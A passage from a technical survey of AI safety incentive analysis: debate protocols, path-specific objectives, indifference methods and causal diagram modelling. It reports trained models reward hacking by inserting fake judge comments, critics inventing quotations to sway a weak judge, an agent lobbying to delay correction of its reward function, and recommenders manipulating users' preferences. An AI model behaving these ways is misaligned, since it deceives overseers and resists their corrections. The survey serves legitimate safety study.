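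Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge mostly summarized what the critic said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on debate. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, which is surprising because much of the theory depends on replies to replies.

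### What happens when debaters train to win

These experiments used debaters that had not been trained against the judge. A judge who does well against untrained debaters may do badly once the debaters have learned what sways her, so $p$ can fall during training.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen model as judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the trained model also learned to write critiques, and its reward as critic was 1 minus its reward as solver. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

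| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two methods differed little at the peak but diverged afterwards. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver had learned to add comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy stayed high for much longer. This matters most when there is no answer key, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

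The critic, however, did not become honest. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward by attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. This fits the diagram, in which the critic's reward depends on the judgment and not on its instructions. In the original proposal, both debaters may defend the same answer, but here the critic was always rewarded for making the solution look wrong, even when it was right.

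Without a limit on length, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

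In a further test, the solver was instructed to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This supports the idea that truth can be the easier way to win, since correct solutions to the mathematics problems were easier to defend. The result may not carry over to questions of value or policy, where a judge has less to check an argument against.

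### Arguments too complex to check

Even an unbiased judge can pick the wrong side if the honest debater can't find the flaw in a false argument. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can quickly prove that the number isn't prime. But to say which range contains a factor, the opponent would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the opponent picks a range at random, it will probably be one without a factor, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in practice when people debated before a judge.

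*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people could check, which gives up much of the efficiency of zooming in on one disputed step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the zooming in but change the opponent's job:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
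2. The estimator gives the probability that each one is true.
3. The prover chooses a smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They then repeat the process on that claim.
4. At the end, a person judges one simple claim.

The prover earns reward in proportion to the errors it correctly identifies. If one range in 100 contains a factor and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each range a 99% chance of containing none. The prover will then usually pick a range where the estimate is off by only 0.01, and earn almost no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover has.

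The diagram also changes because, in every round but the last, the rewards depend on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with one another. Some paths to reward therefore no longer pass through the human judgment.

The protocol rejects some true claims. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts rarely change the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority survives even when a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. If 50 of 99 do, a single flawed study reverses it, and the protocol can't tell a true argument of this kind from a false one. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in how the original version defined stability.)

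The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the second debater can either win by showing that an argument is too fragile or choose one part of the argument to dispute.

Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support its view, when in fact no more than half do. It has then misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those it cites. An opponent that picks a cited paper at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the argument has three levels like this, the chance is at least 1 in 64 per debate, and about 300 debates are enough to catch the lie with 99% probability. Checking every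 part, with 99 papers at each level, would mean looking at nearly a million claims. Honesty is each side's best policy on every question, whatever the other side does, as in the simple model with $p$ above 1/2.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns an answer to each question. All the earlier theory makes the same assumption. Under it, a debater can influence which question reaches the judge but not how she answers it, so the theory ignores the effects of tone, length and jargon on her answer. Keeping the last question short and simple leaves less room for these effects, but the proofs don't cover a judge whom the debaters can sway on that question.

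## Objectives computed in an altered causal model

Debate depends on the path from a statement through the judge to the reward. Several other proposals leave a path of this kind in the real world but omit it from the causal model used to compute the agent's objective and to score or plan its actions. Current-reward-function optimization, for example, scores the future as if nothing could change the reward function, and the counterfactual oracle is scored as if nobody reads its answer.

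### Scoring a recommender on the user's original opinions

The recommender system described earlier has an incentive to influence the user's opinion because of the path $D \to O \to U$ from posts through opinion to clicks. Carey and colleagues suggest replacing actual clicks with predicted clicks $\hat U$, which depend on the posts and on a model $M$ of the opinions she held beforehand. The main arrows are then

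$$D \to \hat U, \qquad M \to \hat U, \qquad D \to O.$$

No path leads from $O$ to $\hat U$, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on her opinion. The system still has an incentive to influence predicted clicks, so it keeps looking for posts she would like. This works only if the click predictor does not already reflect the effects of changed opinions.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives the example of a system that plans a sequence of five posts for a user who leaves the site the first time she does not click. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it changes her opinion of pandas, and she then clicks on every later panda post.

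| Sequence | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her opinion stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system scored on a user's actual clicks shows her pandas, while one scored on her original opinions shows her cats. But the diagram still has an arrow from posts to opinion, so if every available post changed people's opinions, the second system would change them too.

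### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method for agents that act over many steps. It divides the state of the environment into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. A part of the state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it on purpose. A user's political views are delicate, since it may be unethical to rank them at all. The price of an asset may be delicate because the law forbids deliberately influencing it. The bandwidth used by a recommender's videos is robust, because the designers may know exactly what it costs them.

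In the diagram, each action affects both parts of the next state, both parts affect each other over time, and both can affect the reward. Leaving $Z$ out of the reward function would therefore not remove the incentive to influence it, because an agent could still use $Z$ to change $S$. One such path is

$$A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2.$$

A path-specific objective is a training objective that counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. To compute it, the designer assumes a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions and picks a default action $\bar a$. The agent then chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value of

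$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state takes the values it would have had after $\bar a$. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual, but here the agent maximizes it. (Strictly, a path-specific effect also subtracts the reward under $\bar a$, but that amount is the same for every $a$, so it doesn't affect the choice.) The altered diagram has no arrows into later delicate states from the agent's actions or from the robust state. No path leads from the action to $Z$, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

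In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent would first have to push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The person's position is delicate, so the path-specific objective is computed in a model where that position stays at its present value. In this model the short route stays blocked whatever the agent does, so pushing the person gains nothing, and the agent takes the long route and earns 1.

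If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because the objective now uses the person's new position. It would do the same if it had pushed the person in by accident. The agent responds to the current delicate state but does not change it to get reward.

### Choosing the default value

The designer still has to estimate what the delicate state would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do so.

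| Method | Value of the delicate state in the objective | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become under a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | What a rule for its normal development predicts | The designer knows how it tends to change |
| Fixed state | Its present value | It changes little over the period |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. All three remove the incentive even when the estimate is inaccurate, as long as the estimate does not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering. A poor estimate does make the agent worse at its task, because the agent plans for a world that differs from the real one.

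### What experiments cannot identify

Experiments can measure a path-specific effect only in some cases. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the conditions for causal graphs whose variables have independent background causes. In these graphs, experiments cannot measure the effect if some variable $W$ lies on a path included in the effect and also affects the outcome along an excluded path.

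Their example concerns AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if each patient received the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, but only its direct effect is included in what the researchers want to measure.

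Suppose the pneumonia rate is 50% with or without AZT, doctors give antibiotics to exactly the patients who get pneumonia, and only untreated pneumonia is fatal. If AZT doesn't change who gets pneumonia, everyone survives in the imagined situation. If AZT instead causes pneumonia in every patient who would otherwise have avoided it and prevents it in the rest, half of all patients die in the imagined situation, because those who fall ill have no antibiotics. Every possible trial would give the same results in both cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

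The robust state creates the same problem for agents that act over several steps. For example, a user's loyalty to a site directly affects her clicks, but it also affects what she reads and therefore what she later believes. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments can identify the effects their method needs only over a single step. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats such effects as generally unidentifiable without stronger assumptions.

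If we assume that getting pneumonia with AZT is independent of getting it without AZT, we can calculate that a quarter of patients die in the imagined situation. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) likewise relies on independence across counterfactual worlds to identify one path-specific effect. The difficulty is much smaller in a simulator, because the designer can rerun the same situation with a different action. The method is therefore easiest to justify for agents that train in simulation, but the results then depend on how well the simulator represents the delicate state.

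### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to path-specific objectives with different choices of delicate state and default value.

| Proposal | Delicate state | Value used in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | Reward function | Its present value |
| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | Their value before the agent acts |
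| Decoupled approval | Process that generates the reward | Its value after a second action from the same policy |
| Counterfactual reward function | Reward function | The function the agent would have under a default policy |
| Context swapping | The whole environment | The state of another copy of the environment |

In context swapping, a method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, each recommender moves to a different population of users at every step, so it rarely serves the users it has influenced. This weakens the incentive to influence users but doesn't remove it, because the recommender eventually returns to the same population. The method also discourages influence on the whole environment, including parts that the designers would be happy for the system to influence.

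### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. It has 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 copies of the environment. Neural networks recommend articles for 2,000 steps and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the types of article they see. Each network learns by gradient descent, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection can favor networks whose users have developed more predictable tastes.

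The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since building loyalty through good service is legitimate. They set preferences to default values when computing the score used for selection. The policy baseline assumed random recommendations, the state baseline assumed that each user came to like their favorite type of article slightly more at each step, and the third version kept preferences at their starting values.

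Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the networks more accurate.

None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations changed preferences, because users in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations changed them faster, since an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics. The experiment supports the claim that the selection score had been rewarding some of the drift. The test conditions were also favorable, because the researchers could read every user's preferences directly from the simulation.

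### One diagram for two different agents

A path-specific objective appears in a diagram as missing arrows. Other methods remove an incentive by adjusting the size of the reward, and the arrows then stay as they were. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, met this problem with a safety layer for agents whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. The layer uses an indifference method, which compensates the agent so that it expects the same total reward whether or not a replacement occurs. When people replace function $p$ with function $i$, the agent receives an extra

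$$V_p - V_i,$$

where $V_p$ is the future reward it would expect if it kept $p$ forever, and $V_i$ is what it would expect if it used $i$ forever.

Holtman's test case is an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and builds 10 cars per step. It earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people upload a new reward function that gives −2 for petrol cars and 1 for electric ones. The agent can spend part of a step on lobbying, which delays the upload but means it builds one fewer petrol car.

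Without discounting, each step of delay is worth 10 to an ordinary agent, because it earns 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. If one round of lobbying delays the upload by one step, the agent loses 2 in reward and gains 10. When the upload happens, the agent has 19 steps left. The safety layer gives it 190 in compensation, the difference between the 380 it would have earned under the old function and the 190 it can earn under the new one. With this compensation, the agent still loses 2 by lobbying but gains nothing from the delay. In Holtman's simulations, the ordinary agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, while the agent with the layer never did.

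Holtman then drew a CID of the agent with the safety layer and found that it described the ordinary agent equally well. For both agents, the path $A \to I \to R$ leads from an action through the terminal's signal $I$ to the reward. The compensation is part of the function that computes the reward from its parents, and a CID does not show functions. The criterion therefore allows an incentive to influence the signal in both agents, although the compensation is meant to cancel that incentive in the agent with the safety layer.

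In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, he remedies this by drawing two diagrams. A learning-world diagram shows the agent in its real environment, where it collects observations and builds a predictive model from them. A planning-world diagram shows the model in which the agent works out its best action. The agent then takes that action in the learning world.

In the planning world for an agent with an input terminal, all the rewards depend on the signal at the moment of planning:

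$$I_0 \to R_0, \qquad I_0 \to R_1, \qquad I_0 \to R_2.$$

Like the TI-ignoring agent, this agent has no incentive to change or protect its reward function. If people upload a new function, the agent uses it the next time it plans. It behaves exactly like the agent with the compensation, but now you can see in the diagram that the path is absent.

Agents of both designs plan as if the present reward function will last forever, so they can waste work when it is about to change. In one simulation, the car factory agent spent the sixth step installing machinery for petrol cars, just before the upload made petrol cars undesirable, and never used the machinery. The agents are also indifferent only to the terminal's signal. The terminal itself is made of metal, and an agent that makes paperclips might want to use it as scrap. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving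 the agent an easier supply of metal.

Lobbying returned in a second version of Holtman's factory, in which people sabotage the petrol machinery if the agent ignores an upload. There, the agent with the safety layer lobbied at medium levels of lobbying power, but not at low or high ones. The compensation depends on a simulated future in which the agent ignores the upload, and the timing of the real upload changes how much that simulated agent earns.

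### When two variables always change together

An altered model has to predict situations that may never occur. In 2021 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that this can make the recommender design fail. Their example is a mobile game that chooses a new player's first opponent and is designed to sell weapons. If the player loses to a much stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon, they may attribute the loss to the weapon and buy one. The designers don't want the system to manipulate how players rank the weapons, so they score it on the purchases it predicts the player would make if their original ranking had not changed.

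In the first version of the example, the player chooses between a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the player how to use a sword, so only the ranking depends on which opponent the system chooses. With the ranking held at its original value, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword either way, so it has no reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy one.

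In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching someone fight with a mace teaches the player how to use one, so knowledge and ranking now change together. Suppose the longsword costs $5 and the mace $20.

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Equal | $5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | $20 |
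| Mace | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

Computing the altered objective requires the value in the last row, which is $5 if the ranking determines what players buy and $20 if their knowledge does. Both rules fit all the data, and a system that learned the second would still choose the opponent with the mace. It would manipulate players just as before, even though its diagram has no path through their ranking.

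More data might include a few players who learned to use the mace without changing their ranking, but such players would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then base its treatment of every player on what the artist did.

This difficulty differs from the one Avin and colleagues identified. Their result assumes that experimenters can set any variable they like. In the game, an experimenter who could set knowledge and ranking separately would soon learn which of them drives purchases. Nobody can set them separately in a player's mind, so this difficulty arises even for a single decision.

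### Replies and the requirement of stability

Everitt agreed that an agent may still influence a variable on which it has no control incentive, especially if the variable is statistically related to the agent's utility. He maintained that the concept still identifies the agent's instrumental goals, the things it would control to gain utility. He and his co-authors had decided to rename it "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. *Agent Incentives* uses the new name, which makes the concept clearer but does not change what the agent in the game does. Armstrong replied that the danger went beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

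Holtman replied that such designs suppress an incentive rather than remove it. He also proposed holding the player's knowledge, like the ranking, at its original value. That would deal with the mace, but an opponent can affect purchases in other ways, such as by stealing everything the player owns. Each further path the designers cut leaves the system less able to increase sales, which is its purpose. Holtman concedes that anyone who wanted to go that far could more easily choose opponents at random.

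Farquhar and colleagues later made the missing condition explicit. Removing an incentive to control delicate state leads to safe outcomes only if that state is stable, meaning that the agent's unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a hammer. They relate the condition to Armstrong and Gorman's objection and note that the earlier proposals they unified implicitly depend on it.

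One bad outcome is enough to show that a state is unstable, but stability is a matter of degree and has to be judged empirically. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for reward software that designers can isolate, or for political preferences that already withstand pressure from many sides. Such preferences could still be unstable if the content users find most interesting also happened to radicalize them.

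The impact incentive from Carey's thesis, which *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) also uses, gives a partial check. The user's opinion still meets its criterion after the recommender's objective has changed, because the choice of posts affects both her opinion and the predicted clicks.

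## How the choice of variables and arrows changes the result

A modeler can unintentionally change the result by drawing the same system with different variables or arrows. The proposals in the previous section change a diagram on purpose, to give the agent a different objective.

### What makes a diagram accurate

In their 2019 comparison, Everitt and colleagues set two conditions for an accurate diagram. The first is that a directed path should run from X to Y if and only if changing X from outside could affect Y. The second is that if two variables are still correlated among cases with the same values for certain other variables, the diagram must contain a connection that explains the correlation.

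The delivery robot described earlier illustrates the second condition. Its diagram has arrows from the choice of route to arrival time and to noise, and nothing else connects arrival time and noise. The diagram therefore implies that, among trips on the same route, noisier ones are on average no later than quieter ones. This is false if heavy traffic both delays the robot and makes it sound its horn, in which case the diagram needs a traffic node with arrows to both variables.

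These conditions rule out many diagrams, but they still let the modeler merge variables, split them or leave some out. Everitt and colleagues see a trade-off between including detail and keeping the overall picture clear.

### Merging and splitting variables

The main example is the modifiable reward function described earlier. With separate nodes for the task state and the reward function, the diagram shows the tampering path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$. If the modeler merges the two nodes into one larger state $S'_2$, only $A_1 \to S'_2 \to R_2$ remains, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Both diagrams are accurate, but the second doesn't show the tampering path separately.

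Suppose an agent has time either to do its task, for a reward of 1, or to rewrite its reward function so that it always gives 5. The agent rewrites the function. The table shows what the agent's reward would be if one variable were changed to the value it would have had if the agent had done the task.

| Variable changed | Task | Reward function | Reward | Incentive on the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
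| None | Not done | Rewritten | 5 | – |
| Task state | Done | Rewritten | 5 | No |
| Reward function | Not done | Original | 0 | Yes |
| Merged state | Done | Original | 1 | Yes |

When the reward function and the task are separate nodes, the agent has an incentive on the reward function but not on the task. If they are merged into one node, "the state", the agent has an incentive on that node, as an honest agent would.

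Merging variables can create a path. If the robot's arrival time and noise become a single variable called "trip", the diagram allows an incentive on the trip, although the robot has none on noise. Merging cannot remove a path, provided the new diagram has no cycles, so if the criterion rules out an incentive on the merged variable, it also rules one out on each part.

A modeler can also merge several values of a variable into one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the condition that merged values must have the same effects on later variables. Suppose a node records only whether the agent changed something. Doing the task and rewriting the reward function both count as changes, but the first leads to a reward of 1 and the second to a reward of 5, so "a change" has no definite effect on reward. A node for whether a user's opinion changed could have the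 same problem if persuading her and frightening her affect her clicks differently.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this kind of test to models that contain agents. Roughly, a coarse model is valid if it predicts the same outcomes as the detailed one after every intervention that has a counterpart in both, including how the agents react to it. The paper uses the test to justify a coarser diagram of actor-critic learning, which has an incentive that the detailed diagram appears to lack.

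They also tested when a group of people can be treated as one agent. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed individual citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and checked whether a model with one agent per country could predict the new pollution levels. They compared its predictions with a forecast that ignored the change in preferences.

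| Voting method | Error of the forecast that ignores the change | Error of the one-agent-per-country model |
|---|---|---|
| Charging voters for their effect on others (Vickrey-Clarke-Groves) | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Taking the median vote | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Letting a random citizen decide | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Whether the merger works therefore depends on how the group makes decisions. The simulation is a proof of concept with simple assumptions, but the same question applies to alignment proposals. For example, the reward modeling diagram has one node for "the human's" preferences, even when the feedback comes from many raters who disagree.

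### Equal outcomes, different incentives

Even with sensible variables, a modeler can draw a wrong arrow that nobody could detect from records of the agent's behavior. Carey gives two examples in an appendix to his thesis. In the first, the decision $D$ is 0 or 1, another variable $W$ always equals $D$, and the utility is either $W+D$ or $2D$. Only $W+D$ requires an arrow from $W$ to the utility.

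For instance, let $D=1$ mean that a recommender shows a provocative video, and $W=1$ that the user becomes outraged. The video always outrages her, and she then clicks twice. One of the clicks may come from her outrage, or both may come from the video itself.

| Situation | Clicks if $U=W+D$ | Clicks if $U=2D$ |
|---|---|---|
| No video, no outrage | 0 | 0 |
| Video and outrage | 2 | 2 |
| Video, but no outrage | 1 | 2 |

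The third situation never happens, so the two models predict the same outcomes for every policy. But the definition of an instrumental control incentive depends on that situation. In the first model, clicks would fall from 2 to 1 if the video had not outraged the user, so the recommender has an incentive on her outrage. In the second, they would stay at 2 and there is no incentive. (Carey says that $W$ also has value of control in the first model, but this is true only if $W$ can be greater than 1.)

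The recommender shows the video in both models, but the difference between them would matter if a moderator found a way to calm users down. In the first model, the recommender would then lose a click and could gain by getting around the moderator, while in the second it would have no reason to do so.

Carey's other example has utility $W+D$ and reverses an arrow between two perfectly correlated variables, $Y$ and $W$. Suppose half of users belong to a football fan club ($Y=1$) and like football ($W=1$), while the rest do neither. Showing a football post ($D=1$) earns one click from every user, and users who like football click once more. The recommender shows the post, and the expected number of clicks is 1.5.

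If joining the club makes people like football, the arrow runs from membership ($Y$) to liking football ($W$). Membership then has value of control, because a recommender that could enroll everyone would raise the average from 1.5 to 2 clicks. If people join because they already like football, the arrow runs the other way, and membership has no value of control because enrolling everyone would leave the average at 1.5. Liking football has value of control in both cases. The direction of the arrow also determines whether the graph allows a response incentive on membership.

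Not every theory of influence diagrams distinguishes these situations. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), David Heckerman and Ross Shachter define cause and effect relative to a set of decisions. Carey notes that both graphs in each pair are acceptable under this weaker standard. The standard is enough for choosing a post, because that requires knowing only the posts' effects. But incentives also depend on what would happen if $W$ or $Y$ changed while the decision stayed the same, so Carey requires the graph to represent those effects correctly too.

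*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) makes a similar distinction for human decision-makers. To predict the effects of every possible intervention, a person needs exactly the right graph, because a different graph that fits the same data may mislead her. But some mistakes are harmless because they concern variables she can't affect. A central bank, for example, controls interest rates but not government spending. The reversed football arrow is harmless in this sense while the recommender can only choose posts, but not if the recommender gains a way to enroll people in the club.

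### Why interventions settle the question, and when they don't

An experimenter could find out which model is right in each example by changing $W$ or $Y$ separately, because the two models predict different results. She could calm some users after the video and count their clicks, or enroll randomly chosen people in the club and see whether they start to like football.

But somebody has to judge whether the experiment changed only the intended variable. Suppose the experimenter calms users with a note under the video, and clicks fall from 2 to 1. A defender of the second model can reply that the note itself put people off clicking. If she counts an experiment as a proper intervention only when the result fits her model, no experiment can refute the model.

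*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) proves a general version of this problem. The paper lists four properties one might want from a rule for matching real actions to interventions in a model, and shows that any rule with all four is circular. Under a circular rule, every model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment. The paper also describes several rules that avoid circularity by giving up at least one property. For the video, the experimenter could specify in advance which ways of calming users count as changing only outrage.

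Designers can often avoid such experiments for the parts of the system they built. Everitt and colleagues point out in *Agent Incentives* that many causal relationships follow from the design of the agent and its objective. For example, an engineer can read the scoring code to see whether it uses a measure of outrage, although she can't learn from the code whether outrage makes people click.

### What a modeler can leave out

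The reward modeling diagram has no node for the reward model, which is harmless because that model only passes on the influence of the feedback data. In general, a modeler can leave out an intermediate variable by drawing arrows from its parents to its children, unless that variable has background causes that affect several of those children.

Leaving a variable out of a diagram can make it less informative. For example, if an agent could edit the reward model directly, a diagram without the reward model would show an arrow from action to reward, but nothing would identify the tampering.

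Leaving out a variable that affects nothing else in the diagram doesn't change the analysis of the other variables. For example, removing the node for the noise a robot makes doesn't change the analysis of its arrival time, but the diagram no longer shows that side effect.

The reward modeling diagram needs a node for the human's hidden preferences, $\Theta^H$, because they are a common cause of her ratings. Suppose a rater is equally likely to be strict, giving every vague report a 2, or lenient, giving each one an 8. If she gives the first vague report an 8, she will give the second an 8 too. If someone changes the first score to 8 in the database, the second is still equally likely to be 2 or 8.

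Without $\Theta^H$, the diagram is wrong whether or not it has an arrow between the two scores. Leaving the arrow out implies that the first score gives no information about the second. An arrow from the first to the second implies that editing the database would change the rater's next judgment, so an agent would seem to gain more from falsifying one score than it could. The formal definition of an incentive also assumes that the background causes of different variables are independent, so a shared cause needs its own node.

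### When a decision becomes a utility

Leaving out a variable can also change the types of the others. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues classify variables by experiment. Roughly, a variable is a decision if the rule that produces it changes when its consequences change, and a utility if a decision adapts to it for its own sake. They illustrate the effect of leaving out a variable with an example that has three: a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

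| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three diagrams are reasonable. In the first, the designer chooses a blueprint to get correct readings. In the second, somebody chooses what kind of thermometer to make. In the third, the designer chooses a blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer. If a diagram leaves out a utility but includes its parents, the method labels those parents as utilities. If it leaves out a decision, the method labels the decision's children as decisions.

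Leaving a variable out of a diagram could confuse a safety analysis. For example, if a diagram of reward modeling stops at the human's feedback and leaves out the reward, the feedback becomes the utility, and influencing it looks like the system's goal instead of a means to reward.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether something is an agent at all depends on the observer's choices, including where to draw its boundary, which causal variables to use, and what counts as pursuing a goal or adapting. For example, an observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. The labels are still not arbitrary once someone has chosen the variables, because Kenton and colleagues' experiments can then show that a proposed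 label is wrong.

### Advice on choosing variables

Kenton and colleagues offer some advice for the choice itself:

- Include the things an agent might use to exert influence and the things that matter in themselves.
- Make it clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it.
- Give each variable a list of values that covers every possibility without overlap.
- Choose variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one makes a value of another impossible by definition.
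- Distinguish the utility from variables that are only a means to it.

They also advise modelers to keep variables separate from the rules that determine them, which belong in mechanism nodes.

They give a user's preferences as a good example of a variable to include, but preferences often fail the second test. Nobody knows how to set a person's preferences without changing anything else about her, and the research on RLHF raters described earlier suggests that even measuring them is difficult. A node for preferences may still be worth drawing, but it will be hard to determine by experiment which arrows it should have.

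The requirement of logical independence also affects utility nodes. In their work on collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent that wants more bicycles in the world and another that wants fewer. Separate utility nodes would be linked by definition, since nobody could change one agent's utility without changing the other's. They therefore treat utility as a function of ordinary variables, such as the number of bicycles. The two rewards in the debate diagram raise the same problem if each is the judge's verdict counted from one side. But if software stores them as separate numbers, an attacker could change one without changing the other, so separate nodes make sense.

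### Can diagrams of different proposals be compared?

When Everitt and colleagues shared the 2019 paper on a forum, one reader doubted that the diagrams were very useful for comparison. Each box stands for a complicated function, and the reader thought that people can usually learn far more about an AI system from what is in the boxes than from how they are connected. Modelers can also divide a system into boxes in different ways, and the reader thought the diagrams for CIRL and amplification divided the two algorithms too differently for a fair comparison. The reader added that if people need the text to understand a diagram, the text may be the better tool.

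Everitt replied that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes to bring out the key dynamics of each proposal. He attributed the difference between CIRL and amplification to the proposals themselves. CIRL specifies little more than that the robot somehow infers preferences from human actions, while amplification specifies in some detail how to train a system on labels. In his view, the proposals were already hard to compare, and drawing them makes this noticeable. He also defended CIDs because they have a precise mathematical meaning, which he had found lacking in information-flow diagrams.

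A causal influence diagram settles less when a path is present than when it is missing. Debate has the same diagram whether the judge usually recognizes the truth or usually gets it wrong, because the diagram doesn't specify the probabilities that relate its variables. A missing path rules out an incentive whatever those probabilities are.

Everitt's reply explains why the diagrams differ, but a fair comparison still needs diagrams with a similar level of detail. One way to get them is to merge amplification's smaller questions, the helper's answers and the person's combined answer into a single label, which gives the diagram for supervised learning. The two proposals can then be compared on whether the system's output can affect the human's input. It can in CIRL, because the robot changes the state that the human responds to, but not in amplification, because the person produces the label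 without seeing the new system's answer. However, the merged diagram leaves out the helper, so it doesn't show how the helper's mistakes get into the label.

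## How training and the number of agents change the diagram

The conclusions drawn from a diagram also depend on which parts of a system the modeler labels as agents, and on how training produced those parts. A CID leaves the agent's policy unspecified and treats every other function as given. But training can shape other functions too, such as the one that computes the agent's score. *Discovering Agents*, the paper with the thermometer example, deals with both problems by defining agents through experiments.

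### What counts as an agent

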